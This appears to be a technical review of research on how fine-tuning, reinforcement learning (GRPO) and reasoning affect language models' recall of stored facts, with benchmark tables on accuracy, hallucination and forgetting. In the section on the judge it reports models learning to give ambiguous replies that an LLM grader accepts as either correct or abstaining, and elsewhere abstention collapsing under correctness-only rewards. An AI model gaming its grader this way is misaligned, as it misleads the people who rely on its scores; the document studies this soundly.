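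*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Llama 3.2 3B, which had already gone through ordinary pretraining, using 10,000 invented people with six attributes each. The gap was smaller but still large, at 74.7% for mixed training and 35.9% for two-stage training. Both models could still complete at least 97% of the biographical facts, so the two-stage model had not forgotten them.

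The model's accuracy depended on where a fact appeared in the biography. It gave the right birth date, which came first, for 78.9% of people, but the right employer, which came fifth, for only 16.4%. With mixed training, these figures were 89.0% and 64.8%.

To find the reason, Zhang and colleagues examined the models' internal states, the vectors that pass between layers. They trained a linear classifier to predict a person's job from the state produced by a question, then applied it to the state produced by the biography. Its accuracy changed far more in the two-stage model, which suggests that this model represented the same fact differently in the two settings. When they cut the biography down to the single sentence about the job, the difference shrank to less than ten points. The long run of text before the fact therefore seems to be a greater obstacle than the change from statement to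 question. The two-stage model had learned each job as the continuation of three earlier sentences, and a short question does not recreate that context.

Each invented person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order. This probably makes the problem worse than it would be for a well-known person, whom many documents describe in different ways. The setup more closely resembles a company fine-tuning a model on a single copy of its internal documents.

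### Forgetting and replay

None of these methods automatically protects older knowledge. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, practice questions made new articles easier to learn. But after the model had learned those questions almost perfectly, training on the matching articles alone cut its accuracy on the questions to 30%. Training on new articles also lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions from 2019.

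OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT was to mix pretraining text into the later training. Outside developers rarely have the original text, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the special token that marks the start of a text, and it wrote passages resembling scientific abstracts, essays and code. They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a hardware description language, while penalising any change in its next-token predictions on these passages. The penalty almost eliminated the fall in its scores on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

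The penalty worked equally well on text from Olmo 3's training data. Ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse than using no replay at all, possibly because the model also had to learn the new text. The KL penalty in InstructGPT was less effective, but it compared the models only on answers to the training prompts, whereas Marek and colleagues' penalty covers text resembling the whole of pretraining.

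Replay cannot increase a model's capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, until it had little capacity left, and found that it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. They measured forgetting by prediction loss and general benchmarks, so their results do not show whether replay preserves rarely mentioned facts.

Kaplan and colleagues tested individual facts. They froze a copy of the model after one epoch on known questions, then penalised the model in later training when its predictions moved away from the copy's. With this penalty, accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers also preserved old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones, so this method suits a developer who wants to change only the format of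 answers.

The losses were smaller with realistic data. After SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 7.4 points below its peak on known facts but only 2.6 points below the base model. With the frozen copy, it finished 3.1 points above the base model. Unknown facts in the SFT data could plausibly explain losses of a few points between a base model and its instruct version, but the 29-point loss in Gemma 3 27B probably has other causes too.

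### How often current models guess

Released models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience to measure this with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. A model's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers it gives divided by the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

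| Model | Date | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |

The October rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November rate from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, and a rate of 4% would mean fewer than two.

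A model's guess rate does not reliably indicate how much it knows. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, despite its high guess rate. The lowest guess rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% to 51% between OpenAI's previous model and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The fall came mainly from the new model declining to answer more often. That 51% is not strictly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October.

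These differences cannot be traced to a single training stage, because the companies do not release the checkpoints between stages. In Olmo 3 7B, whose checkpoints are public, several stages contributed. Becker and colleagues found that it refused to write 9 of 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims in the biographies it did write rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. More frequent refusals are unlikely to be the main reason this model's PopQA score fell during reinforcement learning, because most of the increase in refusals came during DPO, when the score was rising.

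## Reinforcement learning on short factual questions

Olmo 3 7B's score on PopQA fell by 6.6 points during reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, instead rewarded models for correct answers to short factual questions. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the same institute, gained 6.4 points on PopQA, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.15% to 46.39% on Natural Questions. The training questions did not cover the tested facts, so the models probably stored many of the newly correct answers before this training but rarely gave them.

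The starting models that Yang and colleagues label "base" had already gone through post-training: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, OLMo 2 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The experiment therefore measures the effect of further training. It does not test whether that training restores facts that instruction tuning made harder to recall, such as the areas that Gemma 3 27B stopped giving correctly.

### GRPO on one question

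Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers per question, and another language model, the judge, compared each with the reference answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other reply earned 0. The invented model from earlier, which gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.30 and "Olympia" 0.05 when asked for the capital of Washington state, would earn 1 for "Olympia" and 0 for "Seattle".

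| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0 | −0.5 |
| Spokane | 0 | −0.5 |
| Olympia | 1 | +2.0 |
| Seattle | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tacoma | 0 | −0.5 |

The advantage measures how far an answer's reward lies from the group's mean, in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The update makes "Olympia" more probable and the four wrong answers less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Clipping restrains the update by removing the incentive to change a sampled answer's probability by more than 20% before the model draws new samples. The KL penalty adds only slight restraint because its coefficient is 0.001.

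This formula gives a correct answer a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. If four of the five answers had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.5. If none or all of the answers in a group are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. When the model has a 0.05 probability of answering "Olympia", about 77% of groups contain no correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods, because an answer's advantage depends only on the other answers in its group. Yang and colleagues made up for their small groups by going through the data eight times, which gave each question 40 draws.

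### Controls and comparisons

The model was prompted to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible, without reasoning first. This separates recalling an answer from working it out. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to recall, but lets the model reason. Gains can be small in that setting. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, report an average improvement of 3.22% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

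Yang and colleagues also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. For each test question, they found the ten most similar training questions and used a language model to check whether any of them asked for the same thing in other words. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

They trained on up to 10,000 questions from one benchmark at a time and compared GRPO with three other methods. SFT trained the model on the reference answers. Rejection fine-tuning sampled five answers per question from the model and trained it on one of the correct ones, repeating this for up to 15 rounds. DPO trained the model to prefer the reference answer over its most frequent wrong answer.

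| Benchmark and model | Before | SFT | Rejection fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama | 30.15 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 30.48 | 46.39 |
| Natural Questions, OLMo | 22.79 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 23.06 | 36.91 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 21.42 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 22.94 | 34.12 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 63.54 | 62.35 | 65.21 | 64.40 | 69.89 |
| TriviaQA, OLMo | 54.86 | 57.67 | 59.63 | 55.62 | 65.85 |
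| TriviaQA, Qwen | 49.39 | 51.79 | 53.65 | 52.43 | 59.94 |
| PopQA, Llama | 23.52 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 24.49 | 31.44 |
| PopQA, OLMo | 21.07 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 21.28 | 27.48 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 16.96 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 17.82 | 22.27 |
| SimpleQA, Llama | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| SimpleQA, OLMo | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.88 |

GRPO did best for every model on the first three benchmarks. Its lead was widest on Natural Questions, where it added an average of 14 points and the other methods added far less. On PopQA, however, SFT alone produced 73% to 96% of GRPO's gain. Yang and colleagues say SFT improves accuracy on the training questions but not on new ones, which fits the Natural Questions results much better than the PopQA results.

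SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, shows no reliable gain. The changes are 6 to 17 questions out of 2,192, which could be due to chance.

The result also holds with another algorithm and with larger models. PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, gave almost the same scores as GRPO on Natural Questions. GRPO added 12 to 17 points across Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.1%, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter model without it (34.6%).

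Sampling more answers without training did not achieve this. Yang and colleagues had each untrained model answer each question 32 times and took the most frequent answer, which helped only slightly. Varying the number of votes from 8 to 64 made no meaningful difference. In the example, more votes would only make "Seattle" more certain to win.

Models trained on one of the three easier benchmarks generally also improved on the other two, even after Yang and colleagues removed the facts that the benchmarks shared. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *KARL*, using a different judge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions with GRPO and no reasoning, and its score rose from 38.7% to 56.3% on that benchmark, from 71.6% to 76.8% on TriviaQA, and from 55.8% to 66.0% on biomedical questions.

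### Answering instead of declining

Some of the gain in this kind of training can come from the model no longer saying "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) points out that a reward for correct answers alone treats an admission of ignorance exactly like a false answer, and reports that abstention quickly fell almost to zero under such a reward. The experiment in *KARL* shows how much this can matter, because the prompt invited the models to decline when unsure. These are the shares of all questions in Natural Questions:

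| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41.2% |
| Llama, after | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen, after | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | 37.0% |

Llama declined so few questions before training that at least 11.6 of the 17.6 points it gained must come from questions it used to get wrong. The evidence for better recall is weaker for Qwen, which also gave many more wrong answers after training. If its other answers had stayed the same, Qwen would have needed to get 43% of the previously declined questions right to gain 14 points, a higher rate than on the questions it originally chose to answer. That seems unlikely, so its recall probably improved too. But SFT also stopped Qwen from declining questions and raised its score by 7.1 points, so answering instead of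 declining could explain about half of the gain.

Yang and colleagues' prompt did not mention declining, which should make the effect smaller in their results. They did not count abstentions separately, though.

### Answers the model could already reach

To find out where the gain came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training and counted the correct ones. They call this count the fact's accessibility. They then took the questions that the model had got wrong with greedy decoding and checked how many it answered correctly after training, which they call the repair rate.

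| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Repaired by training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The models never received a reward for these facts, so training must have changed how they answer questions in general. It helped most where the right answer already had a substantial probability. A right answer that appeared in a tenth of the samples before training (a latent fact in the sense used earlier) had about an even chance of becoming the greedy answer.

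The bottom row covers questions that the model answers correctly in more than half of its samples but gets wrong with greedy decoding. Such cases should be rare, but they can occur because the correct answer's probability may be spread over several wordings, while the wrong answer has only one. Correcting these answers probably involves less recovery of memory than correcting those in the other rows.

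The model may have been able to recall a fact even if it never appeared in 128 samples. An answer with a probability of 2.3% would be missing from all 128 about one time in 20. Some stored answers are much rarer. For 9% of questions, the internal scoring method in *Inside-Out* ranked first a correct answer that had never appeared in 1,000 samples. Other newly correct answers in this group could be lucky guesses. Yang and colleagues also report only the questions the model started getting right after training, not those it started getting wrong, so the net effect within each group is unknown.

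In their second test, Yang and colleagues compared the models at different numbers of attempts per question. On Natural Questions, one or two samples from the trained model were about as likely to include a correct answer as 16 or 32 from the model before training. The trained model stayed ahead up to 64 samples, but by 256 the earlier model had nearly caught up. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, and adds few new facts.

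The catch-up is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that guessed at random among a hundred plausible names would also find the right one within 256 attempts 92% of the time. The greedy scores are more convincing. A model needs some information that separates the right name from the wrong ones to put it first on thousands of unfamiliar questions, and the training data did not state those facts. Reinforcement learning could in principle raise the rank of low-probability private details in the same way.

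Reasoning tasks show a similar pattern. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the model scores higher before reinforcement learning than after it once the number of samples reaches the hundreds, and it could already solve nearly all the problems that it solves after training.

### Learning from questions the model never got right

Yang and colleagues also tested which training questions were most useful. They sorted the questions by how often the model had answered them correctly in 128 samples, then trained separate models on equal-sized sets from three groups.

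| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The most useful questions were those that the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples, although they made up only about 18% of the full training data. This is surprising because a group of five wrong answers produces no update, but the model still had a small, nonzero probability of answering many of these questions correctly. An answer with a probability of 0.01 is missed by all 128 draws about 28% of the time ($0.99^{128}\approx 0.28$), and training then draws 40 more.

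| Probability of the right answer | Missed by all 128 draws | Appears at least once in 40 training draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 28% | 33% |
| 0.005 | 53% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 88% | 4% |

These figures are calculated with fixed probabilities, so they understate what happens in training. One correct draw raises that answer's probability, so later draws produce it more often. Success on one question also improves the model on others, as the results on unseen facts show. Yang and colleagues found that the average reward on these questions began near zero and rose steadily. Even with an average success rate of 0.2%, 72,000 draws across 1,800 questions would include about 144 correct answers to reinforce, each with an advantage of 2.

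In *Beyond Reasoning*, a model trained on these questions alone achieved about 83% of the full gain. The abstract describes the questions as driving that much of the gain, which makes the figure sound like a share of a total. However, each of the three groups' figures comes from training on that group alone, and they add up to 184% because the gains overlap heavily. A set of moderately difficult questions of the same size did nearly as well, and combining the two sets recovered the full gain. Easy questions add little because the model usually gets all five answers right and learns nothing from them.

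*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. GRPO tended to raise the probability of solutions that were already common, and it almost never did so for the rarest correct ones. The two findings may be compatible. A problem can have many correct solutions, so a rare one competes with more common solutions that earn the same reward. A short factual question usually has one correct answer, so a rare success competes only with wrong answers.

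The result also casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' explanation that SimpleQA scores stayed flat because rewards were too sparse. Training on questions with even lower initial success rates improved scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Models trained on those easier benchmarks, where rewards were plentiful, still did not improve reliably on SimpleQA. It seems more likely that models of this size lack most of the facts SimpleQA tests, as Yang and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper.

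### The judge

Qwen2.5 72B judged the answers both in training and in the final test, so a model could raise its score by learning what this judge accepts. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem when a language model alone decided whether a reply was correct, wrong or an abstention. Training encouraged ambiguous replies that could pass as either a correct answer or an admission of doubt.

Yang and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators on 200 answers, half from before training and half from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the annotators rejected, and it agreed with them on 89% of the answers from before training and 95% of those from after. They take this as evidence that the models did not learn to exploit the judge.

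However, the same check suggests that the judge overstates the gain. Its only errors were marking correct answers wrong, and it made fewer of them when grading the model after training.

| Correct answers per 100 | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the judge | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| According to the annotators | 56 | 64 | 8 |

Six of the judge's 14 extra points therefore came from recognising correct answers more reliably, probably because the trained models gave plainer ones. With 100 answers at each stage, both gains are uncertain by several points. As a rough correction, applying these error rates to Llama on Natural Questions would change its scores from 30% before training and 46% after to about 38% and 50%, so most of the gain would remain.

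The same caution applies to the repair rates. The annotators accepted 11 of the 55 answers that the model gave before training and the judge marked wrong. The model may therefore have already answered some of the "repaired" questions correctly, but in a form the judge did not accept.

### The expected style of answer

A model can also score higher by learning what kind of answer a benchmark expects, such as a full name or a year without the month. Yang and colleagues argue that the transfer between benchmarks rules out imitation of one benchmark's style. The transfer is evidence against habits specific to Natural Questions, but a general habit of giving one plain answer at the right level of detail would also transfer, because all the benchmarks used the same prompt and judge.

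The SFT results are better evidence against style as the main cause. SFT on 10,000 reference answers shows a model the exact answer style used in Natural Questions, yet Llama's score fell slightly. But SFT on unknown facts also damages recall, which could have hidden a benefit from style.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, given only when an answer exactly matched the reference. Llama then reached 32.12% instead of 46.39%, and the other two models gained only 1.4 and 3.7 points. The researchers attribute this to sparse rewards, since correct answers in different words receive no reward. If copying the reference style were enough to raise accuracy, this reward should have worked well. The weaker results also show how heavily the method depends on a grader that recognises paraphrases.

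Training on a benchmark's questions can teach a model particular answers as well as the expected format. Yang and colleagues removed repeated facts but kept questions that share an answer. Their example is a test question about who wrote the Harry Potter series and a training question about who created Hermione Granger. A model rewarded for answering "J.K. Rowling" to the training question will probably do better on the test question. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that 60–70% of the test answers in three popular benchmarks also occurred in their training sets. The overlap is probably smaller in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because they used only a sample of the training questions.

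Some of the expected answers are also out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that, among questions whose answers change over time, the reference answer was no longer correct for 24% in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA. When the reference answer is outdated, a model earns the reward by giving the old answer, so a learned preference for older facts would count as better recall.

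Two simple controls could test the effect of style directly. Researchers could show the untrained model a few solved examples from the benchmark before each question, which conveys the expected form without changing the weights, and measure how much of the 16-point gap closes. They could also train a second model with a reward for short, plain answers, whether or not they are correct. Yang and colleagues ran neither control, so the share of the gain that comes from style is unknown.

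## Reasoning models and recall in several steps

Yang and colleagues told their models to answer immediately, whereas reasoning models write out a long train of thought first. Developers train them to do this largely through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found that reasoning models usually recall more facts than their instruct counterparts, although such training might be expected to make them forget some. The researchers argue that reasoning models have learned to search their memory in steps.

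### Looking up a medical code from memory

Their main example is code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM, a classification of diagnoses and medical procedures. The code stands for the replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. An instruct model tried to give the description straight away and got it wrong. A reasoning model first recalled the chapter, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, then the procedure.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of instruct and reasoning models on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of such codes, using three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for the answer, and the second also asked for an explanation. The structured prompt told the model to recall the code's place in the hierarchy and then assess each option. The scores below are based on majority votes over three runs, and each gap is the reasoning model's lead in percentage points.

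| Pair | Instruct, direct | Reasoning, direct | Gap, direct | Gap, explanation | Gap, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 54.1% | 77.8% | 23.7 | 15.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6% | 79.4% | 26.8 | 21.0 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.5% | 83.4% | 23.9 | 19.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.9% | 90.5% | 20.6 | 18.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 37.9% | 48.2% | 10.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.5 |
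| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 39.8% | 49.8% | 10.0 | 10.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 54.2% | 64.1% | 9.9 | 10.8 | −5.1 |

The structured prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 17.6 points and R1's by only 1.4. The prompt contains no medical facts, so V3 must already have stored much of the medical knowledge it needed. The share of questions that the instruct version of Kimi K2.5 got wrong in all three runs fell from 29% to 6%.

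However, the direct prompt doesn't test the models on equal terms, because a reasoning model still thinks before it gives its short answer, while the instruct model has to answer immediately. The gap also narrowed partly because reasoning models did worse when they had to follow prescribed steps. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B-A22B, for example, fell from 64.1% to 58.0%.

PopQA has no code hierarchy to navigate, and the gaps there were smaller. With the direct prompt, they ranged from almost zero for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 13.4 points for Qwen2.5 32B. When models were prompted to identify the type of fact and recall related facts first, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 tied at 56.9%, and the two versions of Qwen3 8B also tied. The exception was Kimi K2, whose gap grew from 7.3 to 8.6 points.

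Zhang and colleagues caution that released pairs of models differ in more than reinforcement learning, since their developers combined several training stages. At least one pair may not differ in training at all, because DeepSeek-V3.1 appears to be a single hybrid model with reasoning switched on or off. If so, its 26.8-point gap on medical codes measures the benefit of writing out reasoning before answering.

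If reasoning models are better at searching in steps, their lead should grow with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking models for the nearest common ancestor of two entries in a hierarchy. In the DBpedia ontology, for example, the nearest common ancestor of "CultivatedVariety" and "Psychologist" is "Eukaryote", reached through "Plant" from the first and through "Person" and "Animal" from the second, which makes five steps. They scored how well each model reproduced the two paths, from 0 to 1. On patent codes, with only 20 questions at each depth, DeepSeek-V3 beat R1 by 0.865 to 0.725 at two steps, but R1 led from four steps onwards and was 0.107 ahead at six. The ontology test had 100 questions at each depth and showed the same crossover, with a smaller lead for R1 of 0.054 at six steps.

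### Training on facts the model cannot answer

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B Instruct on one set of PopQA facts and tested it on another. They counted how often each question's subject and answer occur close together in Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. They trained the model on 731 questions whose subject and answer never occur together, and tested it on 208 whose subject and answer do so more than 100 times. The model had failed all of these questions in each of three attempts. The training set should therefore consist of facts the model never learned, and the test set of facts it learned but cannot recall.

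The two sets also shared no type of fact. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while nearly half the test questions asked for a composer.

After GRPO, the model answered 21 of the 208 test questions correctly (10.1%), compared with two (0.96%) after SFT on the same training facts. The larger Qwen3 30B-A3B answered 7.05% correctly after GRPO and 0.64% after SFT. Neither method trained the models on any of the test answers, so GRPO seems to have made some stored facts easier to recall.

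The model started at 0% because of how the questions were selected, so it might have answered a few correctly on a retest without any training. The two correct answers after SFT suggest that this effect is small. But SFT was at a disadvantage, because it used a learning rate chosen for reinforcement learning and trained the model only on facts the model did not know, the kind of training that made Google's PaLM 2 lose known facts. On ordinary PopQA questions, Yang and colleagues found that SFT produced most of the gain that GRPO did.

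The reward rule is a bigger concern. A response of up to 10,000 tokens earned the full reward if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, so training can teach a model to mention several candidates. If the final test used the same rule, some of the 21 successes may be replies that include the right name among wrong ones.

Dolma is also only a stand-in for Qwen's own training data. If the model really had none of the training facts, it was rewarded only for lucky guesses, which are much more likely for a film's genre than for its screenwriter.

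### Fresh samples and penalties for wrong answers

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers, keeps replacing them as the model changes, and makes wrong answers less likely. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by training Qwen3 8B with six objectives on the same data.

| Objective | Source of the answers | Wrong answers | Test questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
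| SFT | Dataset | None used | 0.96% (2) |
| Static rejection fine-tuning | Original model, sampled once | Discarded | 2.40% (5) |
| Iterated rejection fine-tuning | Current model, every batch | Discarded | 9.62% (20) |
| Offline GRPO | Original model, sampled once | Penalised | 3.37% (7) |
| Epoch-refresh GRPO | Latest model, once per epoch | Penalised | 7.69% (16) |
| Online GRPO | Current model, every update | Penalised | 10.1% (21) |

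Fresh samples made a large difference with or without penalties, adding 7.2 points to rejection fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.5) and 6.7 points to GRPO (2.9 to 11.1). When the samples were fresh, penalising wrong answers added only one correct answer out of 208. Zhang and colleagues conclude that penalties contribute little when a model keeps learning from its current answers.

Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's gain to both ingredients, because rejection fine-tuning fell well short of GRPO in their experiments. On Natural Questions, rejection fine-tuning produced 18% to 44% of GRPO's gain, depending on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' test, iterated rejection fine-tuning produced 95% of GRPO's gain.

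The mathematics of these updates favours Zhang and colleagues' reading, at least for perfectly fresh samples. For a reward $r$ and any constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The two sides are equal because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so making right answers more likely makes wrong ones less likely. Rejection fine-tuning on fresh samples follows the right-hand side, with $r=1$ for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO follows the left-hand side, with the group's average reward as $b$. On average, both push the model in the same direction on any question. GRPO's penalties reduce the noise in each update, and its division by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts.

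The identity fails when the samples come from an older version of the model. Yang and colleagues drew new samples for rejection fine-tuning only once per pass through the training questions, so rejection fine-tuning used older samples than their GRPO did. It also learned from at most one correct answer per question in each pass. Their comparison therefore changes the age of the samples as well as the penalties.

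The choice of questions also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues took their questions from PopQA. On that dataset, Yang and colleagues' rejection fine-tuning achieved 53% to 79% of GRPO's gain, which is closer to Zhang and colleagues' result than what they found on Natural Questions.

The two studies also measure different things. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge short answers, given without reasoning, to thousands of ordinary test questions. Zhang and colleagues scored 208 questions that the model had already failed. Their test cannot detect whether penalties help a model keep the facts it already recalls, and it is too small to rule out a useful benefit on facts it does not. The confidence interval for GRPO's lead over iterated rejection fine-tuning runs from −3.9 to +4.8 points, and a gain of 4.8 points would raise the 9.62% score by about half. The interval also leaves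 out variation between training runs.

Researchers could settle most of this by repeating Yang and colleagues' training on Natural Questions with rejection fine-tuning that draws new samples for every batch, tuning each method's learning rate separately and running each method several times. If new samples alone brought Llama close to its GRPO score of 46%, the penalties would be largely unnecessary. If Llama stayed near the 37% it reached with older samples, Yang and colleagues would be right to credit the penalties.

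### Why reasoning text helps with simple facts

Reasoning also helps models answer questions that have no intermediate steps, such as where someone was born. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. All three can answer with reasoning on or off, so the weights are the same in both conditions.

Reasoning raised pass@k on both benchmarks for every model, with up to 100 samples. The gain often grew with more samples, whereas the gain from Yang and colleagues' training had nearly vanished by 256 samples. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although few questions were labelled as complex.

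Gekhman and colleagues found two reasons for the gain. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and single-answer accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode does not explain the whole effect. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

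The second reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that came from reasoning. Meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. Some clues remain even after the explicit answer is removed, because a list of the first nine kings narrows down the tenth considerably.

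Calderon and colleagues also concluded that reasoning mainly improves access to stored facts. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but failed to recall directly, compared with 5–15% of those they had not encoded. They found that more varied answers were not the main cause.

Reinforcement learning can improve this use of reasoning further. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. They rewarded correct final answers and left the reasoning unsupervised. The stricter of their two scores requires an exact match with the reference answer. The looser one extracts a single answer from the reply and checks whether that answer contains the reference.

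| Test | Exact match, before / after | Extracted answer, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% / 63.6% | 60.1% / 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% / 18.2% | 30.7% / 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% / 17.0% | 25.5% / 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% / 3.3% | 3.5% / 4.1% |

Much of the gain in exact match came from learning to give answers in the expected form. The looser score rose by 9.9 points on TriviaQA, but by only 4.2 on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA. Its gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

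Before this training, forcing the model to skip its reasoning lowered its TriviaQA score from 60.1% to 45.2%, so reasoning contributed more than the extra training did. After training, the reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and did not look consistently better. The right answer often just appeared earlier. Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned the original model on its own correct reasoning, sampled once, and this raised the looser TriviaQA score by 3.7 points. Like Yang and colleagues' comparison, this one changes both how fresh the samples are and how wrong answers are treated.

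Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer if some of those facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each piece of reasoning with a web search. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers, and the difference was much smaller, though still present, when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

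### Reasoning training and false answers

The best-known evidence that reasoning training increases hallucination comes from OpenAI's o3. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, published in April, OpenAI (2025) gives accuracy and hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people. If both rates are shares of all questions, the remaining questions went unanswered.

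| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

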